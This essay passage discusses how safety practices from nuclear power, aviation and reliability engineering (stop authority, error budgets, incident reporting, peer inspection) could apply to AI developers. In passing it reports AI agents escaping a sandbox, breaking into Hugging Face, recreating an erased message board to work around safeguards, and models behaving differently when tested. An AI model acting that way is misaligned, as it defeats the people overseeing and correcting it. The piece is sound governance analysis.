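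Deciding in advance who is in command is the lesson that needs the least adapting. OpenAI's Control Room can cut off a research job within seconds, and a halted training run usually sits idle, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. But nurses may be relying on a model when someone switches it off, or an agent may be halfway through moving a database. A program that an agent has already planted on someone else's computer will keep running after the agent is stopped. Each of these cases needs its own safe condition.

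The main change single ownership needs for AI safety teams is more frequent review. The helicopter route over the Potomac changed so little that one review a year would have been enough, but nobody did one. An AI developer may train several models in a year, and a combination that was harmless in March can become dangerous in June because a new model has gained a tool or a permission. It would make more sense for the owner to review the hazard whenever a change lets models do or access more than before.

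### Stopping work without an agreed limit

The authority to stop work is most effective when the person using it can point to a clear limit or requirement. A reactor operator who sees the pressure leave its permitted range doesn't have to debate whether to shut down, and a submarine inspector can reject a weld because the test record is missing. AI safety staff seldom have such clear criteria. Researchers disagree about how a dangerous failure would arise, and a company that sets a threshold can change it.

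It is hard to set a limit by testing alone. By the same arithmetic as for drills, a model that behaves well in 300 tests may still misbehave 1% of the time. Lowering that rate to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, all closely resembling real use. The model may also behave differently when someone is testing it.

An AI company could still set a provisional limit, as Lund did with 53°F for the shuttle's boosters. The company would let agents use only the tools, permissions and running times that have caused no trouble so far, and anyone who wanted to go further would have to show that it was safe. The rule is crude, because a company's record with last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

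Software companies have a better precedent of their own in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Each service gets an error budget, which is the amount of downtime it is allowed. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, its developers hold back new features. Kroll and colleagues argue that this works because leaders commit to the rule beforehand. Leaders can often still override the engineers, but they must accept a written review afterwards.

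A company can set a monthly budget for outages because they are frequent and easy to count, each does little harm, and customers notice them. It can't do this for catastrophes, but it could set a budget for lesser signs of trouble, such as agents' attempts to leave their permitted environment, and stop a training run that exceeds it. The first budget would be a guess, but people would be arguing about it when no launch was waiting. The project's staff would also have a reason to record fewer attempts, so someone outside the project should do the counting.

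A safety team also needs the power to stop work before a model is released. Airlines keep test flights separate from passenger flights, and a nuclear plant needs a licence before it runs, but an AI model can do damage while it is still in training. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with less and less human oversight. A team that can only block releases can't stop either the training or the internal use. Stopping research will meet more resistance than blocking a release, though, because researchers expect odd results and often run experiments to get them.

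### Agents that act faster than people can escalate

An agent that takes one action every two seconds will take 900 actions in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives staff to dismiss a severe alert, and a thousand such agents will take 900,000. The next attack may unfold faster than the one on Hugging Face.

TCAS handles the same problem in aircraft by giving pilots instructions. An AI company can go further and let software halt the agent, as OpenAI plans to do in severe cases, after which people have a deadline to decide whether it may resume. Mistaken stops will do little harm if each job saves its progress every few minutes and can resume from its last save.

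Many warnings are about slower dangers. The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off needed a person to answer them, and a deadline for a recorded reply would have worked for them much as it would in a power station. The deadline may have to be shorter, though. Thirty days would have been reasonable for Hallman's question about the emergency pumps, but some training runs finish sooner than that.

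### Protected reporting without a neutral receiver

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicine and pesticides. They found that a single reporting system seldom serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine hold back their reports. They regard NASA's system for pilots as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't the regulator. A regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents, since a long list can make its work look bad.

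AI has no equivalent of NASA's system. Employees can report to a company hotline or a government authority, and public databases collect incidents from the news and from volunteers. According to Wei and Heim, these databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Their study also suggests that one reporting route won't be enough. With pesticides, farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each know something different, so each needs a way to report. Knowledge was also split in the case of OpenAI's agents, where Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

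A neutral receiver for AI reports would have a harder job than NASA. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can hide who sent a report by removing a few details, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular training run. An account of how an agent escaped from its sandbox could also help someone cause another escape. Wei and Heim point out that people need to share safety hazards to learn from them, but that sharing security weaknesses carries risks. Many incidents with AI agents involve both, so the receiver might have to publish the general lesson first and the details only after other companies had fixed the weakness.

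### An industry that inspects itself

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies began to police one another, adding to the oversight each plant had from its own safety staff and the regulator. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how they came to do this once they saw that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

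The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. Every two years, about twenty inspectors, most of them on loan from other nuclear companies, spent two weeks at each plant. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Plants with good grades also paid lower premiums to the industry's mutual insurer, which would probably have dropped a company that left INPO. INPO now also monitors plant data between inspections, its executive Jeff Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

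Embarrassment was sometimes too weak. In December 1984 inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections, but the plant stayed open until the NRC ordered it to shut. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs, more than three years after the first reports. The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't replace it. Peach Bottom is also evidence against the view of Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, that plants would run just as well without the NRC because INPO would see to it.

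It is hard to tell how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, credits INPO with today's high standards. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him calling its checks "way more intrusive" than the NRC's own. But the NRC also changed its rules after 1979, and INPO had existed for more than twenty years when workers found the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid. Lochbaum (2017) blames the plant's managers, who repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart sooner.

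Companies that share a reputation may also protect it by keeping quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other nuclear companies pressed them to settle. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this as an example of the industry protecting its members.

### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

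One developer's accident could expose all the others to public anger and new laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this shared risk won't make developers careful by itself, because each can leave the expense of precautions to its rivals. Suppose five developers would share the damage from an accident equally, and a precaution costs one of them 20 but saves the industry 50. A developer acting alone would pay 20 and save only 10, so it would decline. If all five took the precaution, each would pay 20 and save 50. They would all be better off with an enforceable agreement, which is roughly what INPO and its insurer gave the nuclear companies.

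Good intentions wouldn't be enough either. If five well-meaning developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 23% chance that at least one releases it.

AI companies would find such an agreement harder to enforce, partly because they compete directly. American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so one could lend another its engineers for 18 months without losing customers. An AI company that did this would reveal its secrets to a rival. The Oil & Gas Journal raised similar objections to an INPO for offshore drilling, including antitrust law, proprietary information and the variety of ways to drill a well. It also said the oil industry was too fragmented. AI is less fragmented, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

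American developers also need no licence to train a model, so no regulator can shut them down the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) attributes the nuclear industry's success to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation. Public trust in AI companies is also fragile, but the threat of regulation varies with the news, and peer pressure may push them to go faster. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because a rival might not pause.

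Newcomers to nuclear power have been slow to join INPO's programme for suppliers, much as one would expect of companies with no running plant to lose. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined. An adviser to another of the companies said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

An INPO for AI would need some independence from the companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty measures for governing AI models while the models are running. It rated each measure under four kinds of governance, and self-regulation without an independent certifier was the weakest. Three of the measures couldn't work at all under self-regulation, because they need a trusted outsider to confirm what a company claims. The comparison left out accredited laboratories and independent auditors paid by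 the companies, which would probably improve the rating.

The Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that several large developers set up in 2023, might grow into something like this, though it has a very long way to go, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The Forum should probably stay out of lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards and was also its chief lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that nearly every company could already meet.

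### How new the problem is

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is much less exceptional than its developers think, and that established safety science applies to it. Their case is strongest for human failures. We can understand why OpenAI's on-call staff in June didn't know what another team had seen in May without a theory of neural networks. The paper also uses site reliability engineering to show that companies can run complicated, constantly changing software dependably if they organise themselves for it.

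The argument is less convincing when a model works against its safeguards. OpenAI's agents started a new message board two days after the company had unknowingly erased the old one, whereas a relief valve doesn't look for a way round its operator. Kroll and colleagues regard unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system as an ordinary surprise rather than evidence of a new capability. Even if they are right, engineers have to plan for a system that responds to their defences. Nuclear plants also have experience of this, though it comes from guarding against intruders rather than maintaining equipment.

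The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich is more concerned with the organisations that use AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he argued that wherever a mistake could be catastrophic, the people and the AI must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Developers cannot foresee every error, so someone has to catch errors while the system is in use. To meet this standard, a hospital might have to do without a helpful model until its staff could reliably spot the model's mistakes. The standard is harder to apply in a research laboratory, because researchers seldom repeat a task as often as aircraft carrier crews, who became reliable by repeating the same landing many thousands of times.

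Other critics doubt the comparison with nuclear technology altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. These works commonly acknowledge that software is harder to inspect than uranium, that AI changes faster, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about the danger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency could copy the institution without the knowledge it depends on. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable measure of a model's ability to deceive.

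*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that training an advanced model takes expensive equipment and a lot of energy, both of which inspectors can find. It concedes that scientists understand the risks of present models better than those of future ones. Hatz adds that even a failed comparison can be useful, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

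Much of this dispute is about treaties and weapons, which have little bearing on whether a safety team should have a deadline for answering warnings. Most of the objections do not apply to the comparison with nuclear power stations, because it is about how people inside a company pass on bad news. The comparison is weakest on measurement, which is also why stop authority carries over only in part.

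### When a copied practice becomes a ritual

Some people who work on AI safety expect borrowed practices to do harm. Pilots can use checklists because people understand flying well and every item has a known purpose. Nobody yet knows which items belong on a checklist for training an AI agent. Researchers given a form that seems pointless will start to skip parts of it, and when nothing bad follows, skipping will become normal. The company will then have normalisation of deviance in its safety procedures, while its executives believe that the procedures are protecting them.

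Kroll and colleagues favour borrowing from other industries but share much of this worry. They describe "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the appearance of safety without changing how it works, and they think a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none. Many AI developers now publish documentation about their models and data, but Kroll and colleagues found little research on whether this makes anyone safer. INPO has long tried to avoid this problem, and it doesn't write its inspection reports as checklists because it wants to discourage box-ticking.

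A company can check whether a safety practice is only a ritual by asking when it last changed a decision. If OpenAI's safety cases have never delayed a training run, either every run was safe or the approvers sign whatever they receive. Someone could find out which by submitting a case with a serious flaw and seeing whether they reject it. A practice that fails this test may still be useful, but the company should fix or drop it before people start relying on it.

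### How far accident reports can be trusted

Most of these lessons come from investigations of disasters, which have an awkward gap. Suppose that 100 companies run similar plants and five of them have a serious accident. Investigators discover that four of the five had ignored an engineer's warning. That looks damning, but it depends on what happened at the 95 companies that nobody investigated:

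| Companies without an accident that also ignored a warning | Accident rate among all that ignored one | Accident rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 76 of 95 | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 19 of 95 | 4 of 23 (17%) | 1 of 77 (1%) |

Ignoring a warning made no difference to the rate in the top row, but was associated with a rate about thirteen times as high in the bottom row. The investigators' figure is four out of five in both rows.

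Investigators also read warnings already knowing the outcome. Dunn's memo stands out in Babcock & Wilcox's files because the accident he feared happened, and the commission had no reason to count equally serious warnings about accidents that never did. Studies of high-reliability organisations start from successes instead, but a lack of accidents doesn't show that any particular safety measure worked.

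Comparisons between similar organisations are more informative, and a few exist. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore oil and gas workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture matter more than any danger inherent in drilling. Differences in weather, equipment and methods of counting may explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

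Controlled tests of whole organisations are rarer still, because researchers can't assign different chains of command to the world's airlines. Nemeth's experiments on dissent used small groups doing a single task. A 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Camacho cites, found that INPO's work had led to fewer unplanned shutdowns, but it relied on a model because there was no American nuclear industry without INPO for comparison. AI companies could run better tests, because they run huge numbers of similar jobs and log nearly everything. They could randomly assign one of two escalation rules to each drill and compare how often warnings get through.

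### Reliability and safety

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Nancy Leveson and three colleagues, makes a more basic objection, that both Perrow and the Berkeley group confused reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires every time, but the specification may be dangerous. Boeing's MCAS software worked as designed when it pushed the plane's nose down in response to a false sensor reading. A part can also fail safely, as a lift brake does when it loses power and clamps shut.

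They thought Perrow too pessimistic, because designers can do more than add backups that make a system more complicated. They thought the Berkeley group too optimistic, because its model organisations did well-understood work and could slow down when conditions were bad. Kroll and colleagues adopt Leveson's answer to the dispute over extra safeguards, which is that a new control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking that model against what the system does. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still, and makes the system both safer and simpler. OpenAI did something like this when it took its most advanced training runs off the internet.

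AI developers can't write down a complete model of their systems, because a neural network's behaviour comes from training and not from a specification. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether Leveson's method, which maps what each part of a system controls and what feedback it receives, will work for AI. They also warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passes the analysis. But a company can draw much of the map without modelling the network, including who may start a run, who receives each alert and who can cut the connection. OpenAI could have drawn such a map before June, and it would have shown no line between the team that had seen the message board and the staff who answered the alert.
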